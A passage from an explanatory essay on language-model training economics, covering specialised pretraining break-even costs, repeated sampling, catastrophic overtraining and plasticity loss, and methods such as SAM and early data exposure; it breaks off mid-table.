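The team attributes the benefit mainly to less overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples instead of learning from them. Fine-tuning used only the specialised data, and test loss started to rise after about five passes. In pretraining, the same examples were mixed with general text and could be repeated many more times before overfitting. The specialised models also needed less adjustment in fine-tuning, so they lost less of their general knowledge. Replay, which mixes some general text back into fine-tuning, didn't make up for the lack of early exposure. An ordinary model with 10% replay still did worse than a specialised model with none.

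### What the field has to look like

Early exposure helped more when ordinary pretraining had covered the field poorly. In a separate test on English-to-Japanese translation, the benefit was about 2% when a tenth of the general text was Japanese, and about 5% when only a thousandth was. This fits Barnett's finding that more pretraining on the same kind of text doesn't remove the transfer gap, since specialised pretraining changes the kind of text.

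The amount of specialised data sets a stricter limit. The benefit kept growing with longer pretraining when there were 300 million tokens of music, but with 3 million or 30 million it shrank and could turn negative because the model repeated the data too often. Holding back the 30-million-token dataset until the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than including it throughout, but the model still overfitted the 3-million-token dataset. The small codebase in the earlier example has only about 100,000 tokens, so pretraining a model around one company's conventions would not be worthwhile, although a widely used programming framework might have enough material.

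The right share also depends on how long pretraining lasts. A 10% share worked best in runs of under 30 billion tokens, but 2% was best beyond about 240 billion. To choose a share without trying them all at full length, the team fitted a formula to shorter runs:

test loss = (A × T^b + C) + A′ × T^b′

T is the number of pretraining tokens. The part in brackets is the training loss, which falls over time because b is negative. The last term is the gap between training and test loss, which grows with repetition when b′ is positive. All the fitted values except A depend on the share of specialised data. The formula, fitted to runs with shares of up to 5%, correctly predicted that a run with 10% would begin to overfit at around 70 billion tokens.

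Specialised pretraining is therefore better suited to heavy use in a few fields than to use across many. Fifty fields at 2% each would fill the pretraining text, and general performance already suffered noticeably when a single field took up 10%. The developer also needs the data before pretraining begins, so a client who signs up afterwards has to wait for the next model.

### The break-even near a trillion tokens

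In the team's economic argument, a company can either download an ordinary 3B model and fine-tune it, which costs almost nothing, or pretrain its own specialised 1B model, which costs much more but is cheaper to run. The team estimates that the 1B model becomes cheaper overall after about 1 trillion served tokens.

A rough check gives a lower figure. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and serving takes about 2. If the small model has N_s parameters and trains on D tokens, and the large one has N_l parameters, then

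break-even tokens = 6N_s D / (2N_l − 2N_s) = 3D × N_s / (N_l − N_s)

With 1 billion parameters, 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, this comes to 300 billion served tokens. Including the compute for fine-tuning would change the result by less than 2%, even with five passes over 300 million tokens.

Part of the difference may come from the size of the larger model. The team built its 3B model by doubling the number of layers in the 1B model, which can't triple the parameters. *Dolma* (2024) gives the original model's size as 1.2 billion parameters. In a closely related family of models listed in *Scale-Distribution Decoupling* (2025), the 16-layer version has 1 billion parameters and the 32-layer version of the same width has 2 billion. If the larger model is only twice the size of the smaller one, the saving per token is smaller and the break-even point rises to 3D, or 0.6 trillion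 tokens.

Prices could account for the rest of the gap, from 0.6 to 1 trillion, if each operation cost about 40% less in serving than in training. That is plausible because operators often convert a finished model to 8-bit numbers, which the same chips process faster. Pilot runs would also raise the figure, since they add to the training bill but not to the saving. Either explanation is consistent with the published figure of "about 1 trillion".

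Other changes to the assumptions matter a good deal more:

| Assumption | Break-even, in served tokens |
|---|---|
| 1B against 3B, same cost per operation | 0.3 trillion |
| Larger model only twice the size | 0.6 trillion |
| The same, with serving operations 40% cheaper | 1 trillion |
| 1B against 3B, with 4 trillion tokens of pretraining | 6 trillion |
| 1B against 3B, with one month of an engineer's time | 2.1 trillion |
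| 1B against 3B, with chips mostly idle while generating | 0.008 trillion |

The fourth row is the most serious problem for the trillion-token figure. A run of 200 billion tokens is short by current standards. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a later open model of the same size was pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, twenty times as many, and the break-even point rises in proportion. A company that downloads a 3B model also gets one trained on far more than 200 billion tokens, so the small model would have to outperform a much stronger model than the one in the experiment. A long run also leaves room for only a smaller share of specialised data, because at 2% of 4 trillion tokens the model would see a 300-million-token dataset about 267 times.

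The engineer's time matters because the computing is cheap. The 200-billion-token run takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 830 hours, which would cost about $2,500 at an assumed $3 an hour. Adding a month of an engineer's time, at an assumed $15,000, makes the project seven times as expensive. In *You probably don't want to fine-tune*, Couch (2026) thinks that even ordinary fine-tuning takes more engineering than the alternatives and probably costs more, and recommends improving the prompt first. Pretraining from scratch takes even more engineering than fine-tuning.

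The last row uses figures from Sardana and colleagues, who assume that chips run at 50% of their peak speed in training and when reading input, but at 1% when generating output. With an average request of 70 input tokens and 215 output tokens, a served token then costs about 38 times what the operation count suggests, and the break-even point falls to 8 billion tokens. In their example of a 70-billion-parameter model that serves 2 trillion tokens, the standard Chinchilla design takes only 1.3% more operations than the best alternative but costs 36% more. The 1% figure describes small batches. A busy service can process many requests together and use its chips much more efficiently, so its break-even point would be higher.

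Equal quality is again a strong assumption. In the published experiments, the small model matched the large one only on proofs. It came fairly close on music but closed less than a quarter of the gap on chemistry, so a chemistry company using it would save money but get worse results. Larger models also benefited more from specialised pretraining. A developer able to do this pretraining on the 3B model could therefore have a better product than either option in the comparison.

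However, a developer that is going to pretrain a model anyway hardly needs a break-even calculation, because replacing 2% of the general text with specialised text costs almost nothing extra beyond collecting the data and choosing the share. The replacement leaves the number of tokens unchanged and had little effect on general performance. For such a developer, the 1.40- to 1.75-fold saving in pretraining tokens is the most relevant result in the work. The trillion-token threshold applies only to companies that would otherwise not pretrain at all.

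DatologyAI, the company behind the research, has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It sells data curation to teams that train their own models, and it advertises smaller models and a cut of at least half in inference spending. This is a reason to check the economic claim, because using a briefly trained 3B model as the alternative favours the company's product. The measured losses come from a careful comparison, and the company's interest is no reason to doubt them.

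A trillion tokens is a lot for one client but not for a popular product. The coding job in Willison's example used about 850,000 uncached tokens, so it would take around 1.2 million such jobs to reach a trillion. Cursor's Tab model handles 400 million requests a day, so at 1,000 tokens per request it would process a trillion tokens in two and a half days.

### Spending on more attempts

So far we have assumed that the model answers each request once. If it can try several times and keep a correct answer, the amount of time a developer should train it changes. A small model is less likely to succeed on each attempt than a large one, but it can make more attempts for the same money.

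*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* treats this as a choice of three numbers: the model's size N, its pretraining tokens D and the number of attempts k. There are two separate budgets, one for training and one for each token of an answer:

6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_inf

The goal is to maximise pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. Most of the experiments allow 2 billion operations per token of answer, which is enough for one attempt by a model with 901 million parameters or 27 attempts by one with 37 million.

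Suppose the large model solves half the problems at the first attempt and the small one solves 5%. If the small model had a 5% chance on every problem, 27 attempts at each would solve 75% of them, more than the large model solves in one. But if it has a 10% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, its average is still 5%, and 27 attempts solve only 47%, because repeated attempts don't help with problems it can never solve. The researchers therefore modelled how difficulty varies from problem to problem instead of using the average success rate.

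They fitted two kinds of scaling law to 106 models, ranging from 5 million to 901 million parameters. One adds a term for repeated attempts to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

The other predicts pass@k directly from the spread of difficulty. Both recommend models that are much smaller, and trained for much longer, than the Chinchilla guideline suggests.

To test the recommendation, the researchers trained 21 models well beyond the guideline. At the largest training budget, the best of these beat the best Chinchilla-style model on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9%, while one with 455 million scored 27.3%. On simple arithmetic reasoning, the smaller model scored 57.9% and the larger one 18.4%. The smaller model's training works out to about 115 billion tokens, or about 3,100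 per parameter.

The comparison probably favors overtraining somewhat. On five of the tasks, the Chinchilla-style model had 901 million parameters, so the budget allowed only about 5 training tokens per parameter instead of the usual 20, and the model was allowed a single attempt. Some of the scores are also too low to mean much in practice. On one set of school science questions, the better model solved 0.14% and the other 0.07%. All the models were far smaller than those developers sell, so the recommendation for large systems is an extrapolation.

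The overtrained models kept a smaller advantage after fine-tuning. They stayed ahead in all six comparisons, which covered three sets of questions and two fine-tuning methods. When the training counted only errors in the answers, which is the usual way to fine-tune a chatbot, the best overtrained model solved 66.8% of one set of science questions, against 57.6% for its competitor. On the other two sets it solved more than twice as many as its competitor, though still under 10%. The best amount of overtraining was lower for fine-tuned models than for base models, which fits earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

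### Who picks the right answer

Pass@k gives credit if any of the k attempts is correct, but a customer wants one answer, so the system needs a way to identify a correct attempt. Additional drafts are useful to a coding assistant because a test suite can check whether each one works, though it can't check whether a reviewer will like the design.

*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) examines how training changes the value of extra attempts, assuming a perfect checker. In its simple mathematical model, a network's features stay frozen, only the last layer learns, and some examples are inherently harder than others. The failure rate after k attempts falls roughly as k^−β, and more training data raises β up to a limit set by how common the hardest examples are. Halving the failure rate takes twice as many attempts when β is 1, but only about 41% more when β is 2. Levi's rule is to spend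 on training until β stops rising, then on attempts. Because this training makes later attempts more valuable, a developer that plans to use many attempts has an additional reason to train well first.

Extra attempts can do harm when the checker makes mistakes. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analysed a model whose attempts are scored by an imperfect judge. If the judge is nearly right, more attempts always help. If it is badly wrong, error grows beyond a certain number of attempts, because a larger selection is more likely to include an answer that the judge wrongly rates highly. They also observed a best number of attempts in experiments with language models on school mathematics. In their theory, the advantage of more attempts over more training data shrinks as tasks get harder. A developer with difficult tasks and no reliable checker should therefore put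 more of its money into training.

### More attempts aren't learning

Sampling sixteen answers doesn't change a system's weights or files, though it can look like adaptation because the system solves problems that it failed on the first try. The same request will need sixteen attempts again tomorrow, and the customer will pay for all of them. Learning has an upfront cost, but each request then needs fewer attempts.

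The two can be compared directly. Suppose fine-tuning on D_f tokens, counting repetitions, makes a model as reliable in one attempt as it previously was in k. Training costs 6N × D_f operations, and each request of ℓ output tokens then saves 2N × (k − 1) × ℓ. The model's size cancels out, so fine-tuning pays after

m > 3D_f / ((k − 1)ℓ) requests.

With 10 million training tokens, sixteen attempts per request and answers of 2,000 tokens, training breaks even after 1,000 requests. A software company that asks for the same kind of change every day would reach that number quickly. For a problem that comes up once, such as tracking down an unusual bug, sampling is the better choice.

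A system can also learn from its attempts by keeping the ones that passed the check. It can train on them, which is close to the reinforcement learning described earlier, or write what worked to a file. The compute used for the attempts then counts as part of learning, and the developer can recover it over later requests of the same kind. The joint budget doesn't account for this, because its inference limit applies to each token of an answer, however many requests the system serves. It therefore can't be used to work out when learning takes less compute than trying again.

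### Which conditions favour spending early

The results favour early spending under different conditions, and sometimes under opposite ones:

| Early spending | Favoured when | Not favoured when |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to learn, from Lange and Sprekeler | Tasks differ a lot, feedback is clear and each client stays long enough | One habit suits nearly everybody, or clients leave before learning pays |
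| Adding a field to pretraining, from DatologyAI | The field is known in advance, poorly covered on the web and has hundreds of millions of tokens | Data is scarce, fields are many, or a strong open model already exists and traffic is low |
| A smaller model with longer training, from Sardana and colleagues | Served tokens approach or exceed the pretraining tokens | Usage is low or hard to predict |
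| The same, for repeated attempts, from *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* | A reliable checker exists and the small model sometimes succeeds | Nothing can identify the right answer, or the small model never finds it |

Variety among customers favours an outer loop over specialised pretraining. If a hundred companies have different conventions, the model has many different things to learn, and no single dataset is worth repeating in pretraining. If they all use the same unusual framework, the developer can teach it once, which leaves each assistant less to learn. Both groups could generate the same total traffic, so a developer that forecasts only served tokens could choose the wrong investment even if its forecast is exactly right.

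## Whether longer pretraining makes a model harder to adapt

Overtraining a small model can save money when a developer expects heavy traffic, but that calculation assumes that further pretraining never makes the model worse. Several experiments since 2025 have suggested that longer pretraining can improve a model's scores at release but lower its scores after fine-tuning. Suppose long pretraining saves a developer $1 million in serving costs but adds $100 in tuning and checks each time the assistant is adapted to a company. The added costs would cancel out the saving after 10,000 companies.

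Forgetting and loss of plasticity are easy to confuse. An assistant has forgotten something if it writes worse JavaScript after learning a company's conventions, and has lost plasticity if it needs twice as many examples to learn those conventions. Most of the evidence on long pretraining concerns forgetting, and the evidence on plasticity comes from much smaller models.

### Fine-tuning OLMo-1B at different ages

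The developers of OLMo-1B, an open language model, published copies of it saved at many points during pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned these checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for every checkpoint.

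The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, but the fine-tuned versions got worse beyond about 2.5 trillion. The fine-tuned model with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored lower than the one with 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and by 2% on ARC, a set of school science questions. It was only about as good as a fine-tuned model with half its pretraining.

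Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. The effect is smaller than the name suggests, but the last 700 billion tokens took 23% of the pretraining compute, and for this purpose the developer would have done better without them. Unlike in ossification, both models had plenty of pretraining, and the one with less did better.

The damage depended on the task. When the team fine-tuned the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, longer pretraining didn't hurt the image scores, but it did hurt scores on some language tests, such as one on everyday physical common sense, where the model lost some of its earlier ability as it learned the new task.

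Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens, but they may not have been trained long enough to show it. OLMo-1B has about 1.2 billion parameters, so the effect began at roughly 2,100 tokens per parameter, while a 7-billion-parameter model has had only about 430 after 3 trillion tokens. If this ratio determines when the effect begins, the larger model wouldn't show it until nearly 15 trillion tokens.

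### Progressive sensitivity

To find out why a better model would be more fragile, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text. They then added random noise to the finished weights θ:

θ̃ = θ + ε, with ε ~ Normal(0, γ²Σ)

Σ describes how widely the weights varied before training began, and γ sets the strength of the noise. The model learns nothing from noise, so the test measures only how much a change of a given size harms the model. At every noise strength tested, the harm grew with the number of pretraining tokens. The paper calls this progressive sensitivity.

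The base model improves quickly at first and then more and more slowly, while the harm from noise keeps growing. The noisy model's error therefore falls and then rises as pretraining continues. With stronger noise, it starts rising after fewer tokens.

The team also proved that this happens in a simple two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But noise can now disturb that feature too, which adds 2dγ²σ, where d is the width of the network. A feature weaker than 2dγ² therefore does more harm than good. Suppose that threshold is 2 and the data has features of strength 5, 3 and 1:

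| Features learned | Loss without noise | Added by noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| One | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Two | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Three | 0 | 18 | 18 |

(This omits a constant that is the same in every row.) The network should learn all three features if there is no noise, but stop after two if there is.

Fine-tuning produced the same U-shaped curves when the learning rate was fixed. In practice, people tune the learning rate, and a sensitive model may do well with a lower one. When the 30-million-parameter model was fine-tuned at the best rate for each checkpoint, very long pretraining eventually worsened its prediction of ordinary web text on four of six tasks, but worsened its fit to the new task on only two. Even in this experiment, which was designed to produce the effect, the harm was more often forgetting than poorer learning of the new task.

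The effect of longer pretraining depends on how quickly the best learning rate for fine-tuning falls as pretraining gets longer. If it falls quickly, the model keeps improving on both the new task and its old abilities. If it hardly falls, the model eventually gets worse at both. Between these cases, the model keeps improving on the new task but loses some of its old abilities.

### More tokens or smaller steps

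The OLMo-1B checkpoints have a confound. They all came from one run, and developers normally lower the learning rate during pretraining, so later checkpoints had seen more text but had also been training with smaller steps. Springer and colleagues removed this difference in their small runs by giving each model its own schedule that ended at a learning rate of zero. Sensitivity still increased with the number of tokens.

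Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, nevertheless argue that the falling learning rate causes most of the trouble in large models. Their argument is about curvature. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, the pretraining loss rises by roughly

½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ

where ‖Δ‖ is the size of the change and κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in that direction. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use this approximation, which holds for small changes. The same update does twice as much harm to a model that sits where the curvature is twice as high.

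Large training steps keep a model out of narrow valleys. In the MAML example, each step multiplied the distance from the optimum by 1 − α × curvature, where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.2, any curvature above 10 makes each step overshoot by more than the last, so the model can't stay there. In general, the curvature limit is 2/α. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth raises the limit tenfold and lets the model settle into much narrower valleys, where it predicts better but later changes harm its predictions more. Language models train with more complicated optimisers, so they follow this rule only loosely.

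Rofin and colleagues tested the idea on published checkpoints. For two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM 3B, the learning rate was constant for most of pretraining and fell only at the end. Both models' sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the learning rate was constant, then jumped when it fell. In SmolLM, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If the number of tokens were the main cause, sensitivity and forgetting should have risen much earlier.

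Evidence from quantisation supports the same conclusion. Quantisation rounds a model's weights to fewer bits so that it costs less to run, which is another small change to every weight. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) reports that in open models the damage from rounding rises abruptly as the learning rate falls, regardless of how much text the model has seen. It concludes that differences in learning rate mostly explain earlier findings that attributed the damage to the amount of data.

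Rofin and colleagues concede that proving cause and effect would require retraining a model with a different learning rate schedule. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of comparison in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained otherwise identical 1-billion-parameter models with either a falling or a constant learning rate. The falling rate led to two to three times as much average curvature as the constant rate.

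The small runs still need an explanation, because the longer ones were more fragile even though all of them ended at a learning rate of zero. One possible explanation is that their schedules stretched with the length of the run, so longer runs spent more steps at very low learning rates. Watts and colleagues found some support for this in models with 60 million parameters. Lowering the learning rate over the last 5% of training led to less forgetting than lowering it over a longer period, although lowering it over the last 20% gave the best pretraining loss. On the current evidence, a developer can probably avoid a good part of the damage without training on fewer tokens.

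The choice of fine-tuning recipe can also make a model look less adaptable than it is. *Experiment 950*, a report from the open-model project Marin, suggests that training for a long time at a high learning rate produces larger weights, which need larger updates before the model's behaviour changes. Such a model can seem hard to fine-tune with settings designed for another model, and raising the fine-tuning learning rate fixed many of the differences. To avoid forgetting, however, Rofin and colleagues recommend the smallest fine-tuning learning rate that still teaches the task well enough. In their tests, models that reached the same fine-tuning loss with smaller steps kept more of their general ability. A company comparing base models for its coding assistant should therefore try several learning rates on each model before rejecting any of them.

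### The scaling law for plasticity loss

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) directly measured whether long pretraining makes a model slower to learn, which none of the evidence above shows. The team, from the AI company Zyphra, trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers). The models learned English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the sequence with fresh text.

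After each cycle, the team trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which the cycle had left out, and then discarded the copy. They averaged the copy's error over that training, so a model scored well if it learned quickly. This measure doesn't include forgetting, because the team didn't test the copy on the other languages.

At first, more training usually helped, since knowing other languages makes Vietnamese easier. The 314-million-parameter model's average error fell by more than 1.5%. Eventually, however, every model began to learn Vietnamese less well, and the smaller ones reached that point sooner. The onset was at the sixth task for the two smallest models and at the 118th for the largest, where each task is 5 billion tokens of one language. The team fitted this law:

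T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

T is the number of tasks before learning starts to worsen, and P is the number of parameters. For a model with 1 billion parameters, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million, so T is about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 7 billion parameters, the law gives about 9 trillion tokens.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that both figures are consistent with the OLMo results, where the 1-billion-parameter model showed problems after about 2.5 trillion tokens and the 7-billion-parameter models showed none by 3 trillion. But this agreement is weak evidence, because the law's predictions are so uncertain that almost any result from the OLMo models would have been consistent with them. The law fits even its own data loosely. It predicts an onset at about 32 tasks for the 53-million-parameter model, but the actual onset was at 54. Refitting the eight published points gives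 a 95% prediction range of about 0.5 trillion to 6 trillion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model and about 2 trillion to 44 trillion for a 7-billion-parameter model.

The team also concludes that making models larger brings diminishing returns, because the exponent is below 1. However, its standard error is 0.10, so the estimate is less than two standard errors from 1. If the exponent were 1, plasticity loss would begin at the same number of tokens per parameter in every model, and the amount of training possible before it began would grow in proportion to model size.

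The effects are small. In the 5-million-parameter model, the choice of the last language before Vietnamese changed the average error by up to 1.7%, more than most of the trends the team was looking for. To locate the onset, the team had to limit the extra measurements to three languages with similar effects and smooth the results. The onset is the point where a model learns best, so a model that has just passed it is still close to its peak. The 1.8 trillion token figure is therefore not the point where a model stops being trainable.

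Even so, the result is hard to dismiss. The learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up in each task, so a falling learning rate can't be the cause. The three smallest models also showed the same decline when the team mixed all eight languages together, as in ordinary pretraining. With mixed languages, the 27-million-parameter model became worse at learning than at its first measurement after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when it trained on the languages in turn.

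The team looked inside the networks for a cause of the decline and didn't find one. Weights tended to grow, and some attention heads came to focus on very few words or on nearly all of them equally. Some units became almost inactive, including more than 95% of those in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model. But none of these changes reliably tracked the decline. For example, the 106-million-parameter model's weights shrank for a dozen cycles while its learning got worse.

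Researchers disagree about whether catastrophic overtraining is a loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count the OLMo result as an example of plasticity loss. Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as having more plasticity, because they learn new features and lose old ones more readily. The second description fits the OLMo experiments better, since performance fell most consistently outside the fine-tuning task. The lower AlpacaEval score is harder to explain this way, but following instructions also depends on general abilities that the model may have forgotten.

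### Evidence from larger models

There is much less evidence for models of the size that companies use. Watts and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the original overtraining study, again saw sensitivity increase with pretraining, but in models of 20 million to 150 million parameters. Rofin and colleagues, who work independently of that group, ran most of their experiments on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They showed the jump in sensitivity for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, which makes forgetting more likely, but they didn't measure forgetting in that model.

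Other results favour long pretraining. In Shen and colleagues' chess and mathematics experiments, more pretraining made models improve faster under reinforcement learning. However, their language model was trained on at most about 200 tokens per parameter, a tenth of the level at which OLMo-1B became harder to adapt. Other researchers overtrained tiny models well beyond that level for repeated sampling, and these still outperformed models of other sizes after fine-tuning, though by a smaller margin. Because the comparison was with models of other sizes, it doesn't show whether the tiny models would have done better with less pretraining.

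For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Zyphra law predicts an onset at about 10 trillion tokens. The smallest of the original Llama 3 models, which was trained on 15 trillion, would be past that point. For 70 billion parameters the law predicts about 60 trillion, although that model would be more than 200 times the size of the largest one in the experiment. If long pretraining does reduce adaptability in commercial systems, small models built for cheap serving are the most likely to be affected, and companies can also most easily afford to fine-tune these. A direct test would be to take an 8-billion-parameter model pretrained at a constant learning rate and fine-tune successive checkpoints from between 5 and 15 trillion tokens.

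### Ending pretraining differently

If a falling learning rate does much of the damage, a developer can simply leave it high. Yano and colleagues compared models with a constant learning rate after warm-up against the best of several falling schedules, and searched for the best fine-tuning rate for each. In some runs they added mid-training, a shorter stage on higher-quality text before fine-tuning. The table gives the constant schedule's lead or deficit in points, averaged over several tests:

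| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | −0.3 | +1.4 |

Models trained with the constant schedule performed worse in every comparison before fine-tuning but better in every comparison afterwards. The gains are small, but their consistency is more convincing than any single figure. The results at 8 billion parameters are the best evidence that pretraining choices affect adaptability in a model of commercial size. They don't show that longer pretraining is harmful at that size, because the experiment varied the schedule, not the number of tokens.

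A single pretraining run can produce one model for clients who fine-tune and another for those who don't. The developer can hold the learning rate constant for most of the run, save a copy of the model, and then lower the rate in a short final phase. Clients who fine-tune would start from the saved copy, while those who adapt the assistant through context and files would get the finished model, which scores better without fine-tuning. The added cost would come mainly from storing, testing and supporting two versions.

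Watts and colleagues reduce curvature more directly, with a method called sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM. Instead of minimising the loss at the current weights, SAM minimises the worst loss within a small distance ρ of them:

minimise over θ: max L(θ + ε), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Each step of SAM first moves the weights in a direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. In 60-million-parameter models pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after standard pretraining and by 0.1 after pretraining with SAM, when both models reached the same loss on the code. The advantage grew with longer pretraining. It also held when the two base models had the same pretraining loss, so slower learning under SAM doesn't fully explain it.

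SAM needs two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training. But the team got much of the benefit by using it only near the end. They trained OLMo-2-1B, which had already seen 4 trillion tokens, on another 50 billion with SAM. Compared with the standard recipe for that stage, this reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems and by 40% after rounding the weights to 4 bits. Doubling the compute for 50 billion tokens adds a little over 1% to the whole run, or about 12,000 dollars if pretraining costs 1 million. At 100 dollars saved per company, the developer would recover that after about 120 companies.

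### Stronger weight decay

After each gradient update, weight decay subtracts γλθ from each weight θ, where γ is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. At a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight that received no gradient updates would halve in about 23,000 steps with the usual λ of 0.1, or about 2,300 steps with a λ of 1.0.

Han and colleagues pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different values of λ and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including reasoning, common sense and safety. The last column below gives the best value for the reasoning tasks.

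| Model design and size | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 0.5 and 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The value of λ that gave the best results after fine-tuning was always above the default of 0.1. The same value also gave the best pretraining loss only in the largest model. Changing λ takes no extra compute, so the main drawbacks are the trial runs needed to find a good value and, for the other models, a slightly worse base model.

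A developer can't tell from these values what λ to use in a very long run. The best λ after fine-tuning fell from 1.0 at 20 tokens per parameter to 0.3 at 140, and OLMo-1B's trouble began at fifteen times that last ratio. Han and colleagues think the best value may keep falling as training gets longer. Stronger weight decay might postpone the decline in the Zyphra experiments, which used 0.1 throughout, but growth in the weights explained that decline poorly.

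### Showing the model later material early

Fine-tuned models are often fine-tuned again. For example, the developer of a coding assistant might train a base model to follow instructions, and a client might then train it on the company's repository, which can undo some of the developer's work. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the developer can protect that work by mixing some of its fine-tuning data into pretraining.

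In their main experiment, they pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text. Some models also saw part or all of a music dataset once during pretraining. The team then fine-tuned every model on the music data until it stopped improving, and afterwards on chemistry. Before the chemistry stage, all the models were almost equally good at music. After it, those that had seen more music data during pretraining had kept more of that ability. A developer that tested its models only before release, and not after further fine-tuning, would have seen practically no difference.

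In that experiment, early exposure meant additional training on the music data. Feng and colleagues also tested models that saw each music example exactly once, either during pretraining or afterwards. Moving more of the data into pretraining made these models worse at music immediately after fine-tuning, but they retained more later. Splitting the data between the two stages gave the best lasting performance. The general benefit of early exposure also appeared with instruction-following data and in models with 1 billion parameters.

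DatologyAI's specialised pretraining, which repeated the data many times, improved the fit immediately after fine-tuning. A single early pass barely changed that fit but made the learning last longer. A developer that expects its clients to fine-tune may therefore benefit from including a dataset even if it can't repeat the data.

Early exposure can't protect a client's own conventions, because the client's code arrives after pretraining has ended. Feng and colleagues found that replay and dropout can help with such late material when used during the first round of fine-tuning. Dropout switches off random parts of the network at each step so that no ability depends too heavily on a few of them. Both measures made the new abilities more durable in the next round and added to the benefit of early exposure. A company that expects to update its assistant again in six months could use them when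 it first trains the assistant on its repository.

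## What models retain from updates made during use

Replay and dropout protect what a model learns in a planned round of fine-tuning. It is less clear whether test-time updates last, and the value of preparing a model for them depends partly on what it can still do when the text it was updated on is no longer available.

Researchers use these updates to compress a long input, to search for a better solution to a single problem whose solutions a program can score, or to remember something a user said once. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. Most of the updates are temporary. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and orders methods by how long the improvement lasts. A revised answer helps only in the current episode, a test-time weight update lasts for a session, and changes to an agent's files and tools can accumulate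 indefinitely. The survey also mentions newer variants that turn discarded reasoning into lasting memories or periodically move the contents of the context into the weights.

### Compressing a long input

TTT-E2E needs an outer loop during training. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds updates to a model that has already been pretrained. Each MLP layer in such a model has three matrices. Two turn the layer's input into a list of activations, z, and the third, W, turns z into the layer's output. In-Place TTT freezes the first two and updates W, so it adds no new layers to the main network and leaves attention unchanged.

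The model reads the text in chunks. For each token t, the method takes the activations zₜ as a key and computes a value vₜ from the embeddings of nearby tokens, including those that come next. After each chunk it adds the products of values and keys to the matrix:

W ← W + η Σ vₜzₜᵀ, summing over the tokens t in the chunk

If a later token produces activations similar to zₜ, the layer's output will contain some of vₜ, which pushes the prediction towards whatever followed last time. For example, if a file imports an internal date library near the top, the library's name becomes a more likely continuation when a similar line appears 50,000 tokens later. Earlier designs computed the value from the current token alone. Feng and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that this hardly changes the score given to the correct next token, whereas a value based on the next token raises it.

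Because each update is a sum, the chips can compute every chunk's contribution in parallel and then add them up. Chunks of 512 or 1,024 tokens worked best. At the end of each document, the software resets W to its pretrained values, so nothing the model has read carries over to the next document.

The model still needs some training to use these updates well. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on about 35 billion more tokens of long text with the updates switched on. They trained a second copy on the same text without updates. The table gives average scores on RULER, a set of tests of finding and tracking information in long inputs:

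| Input length in tokens | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
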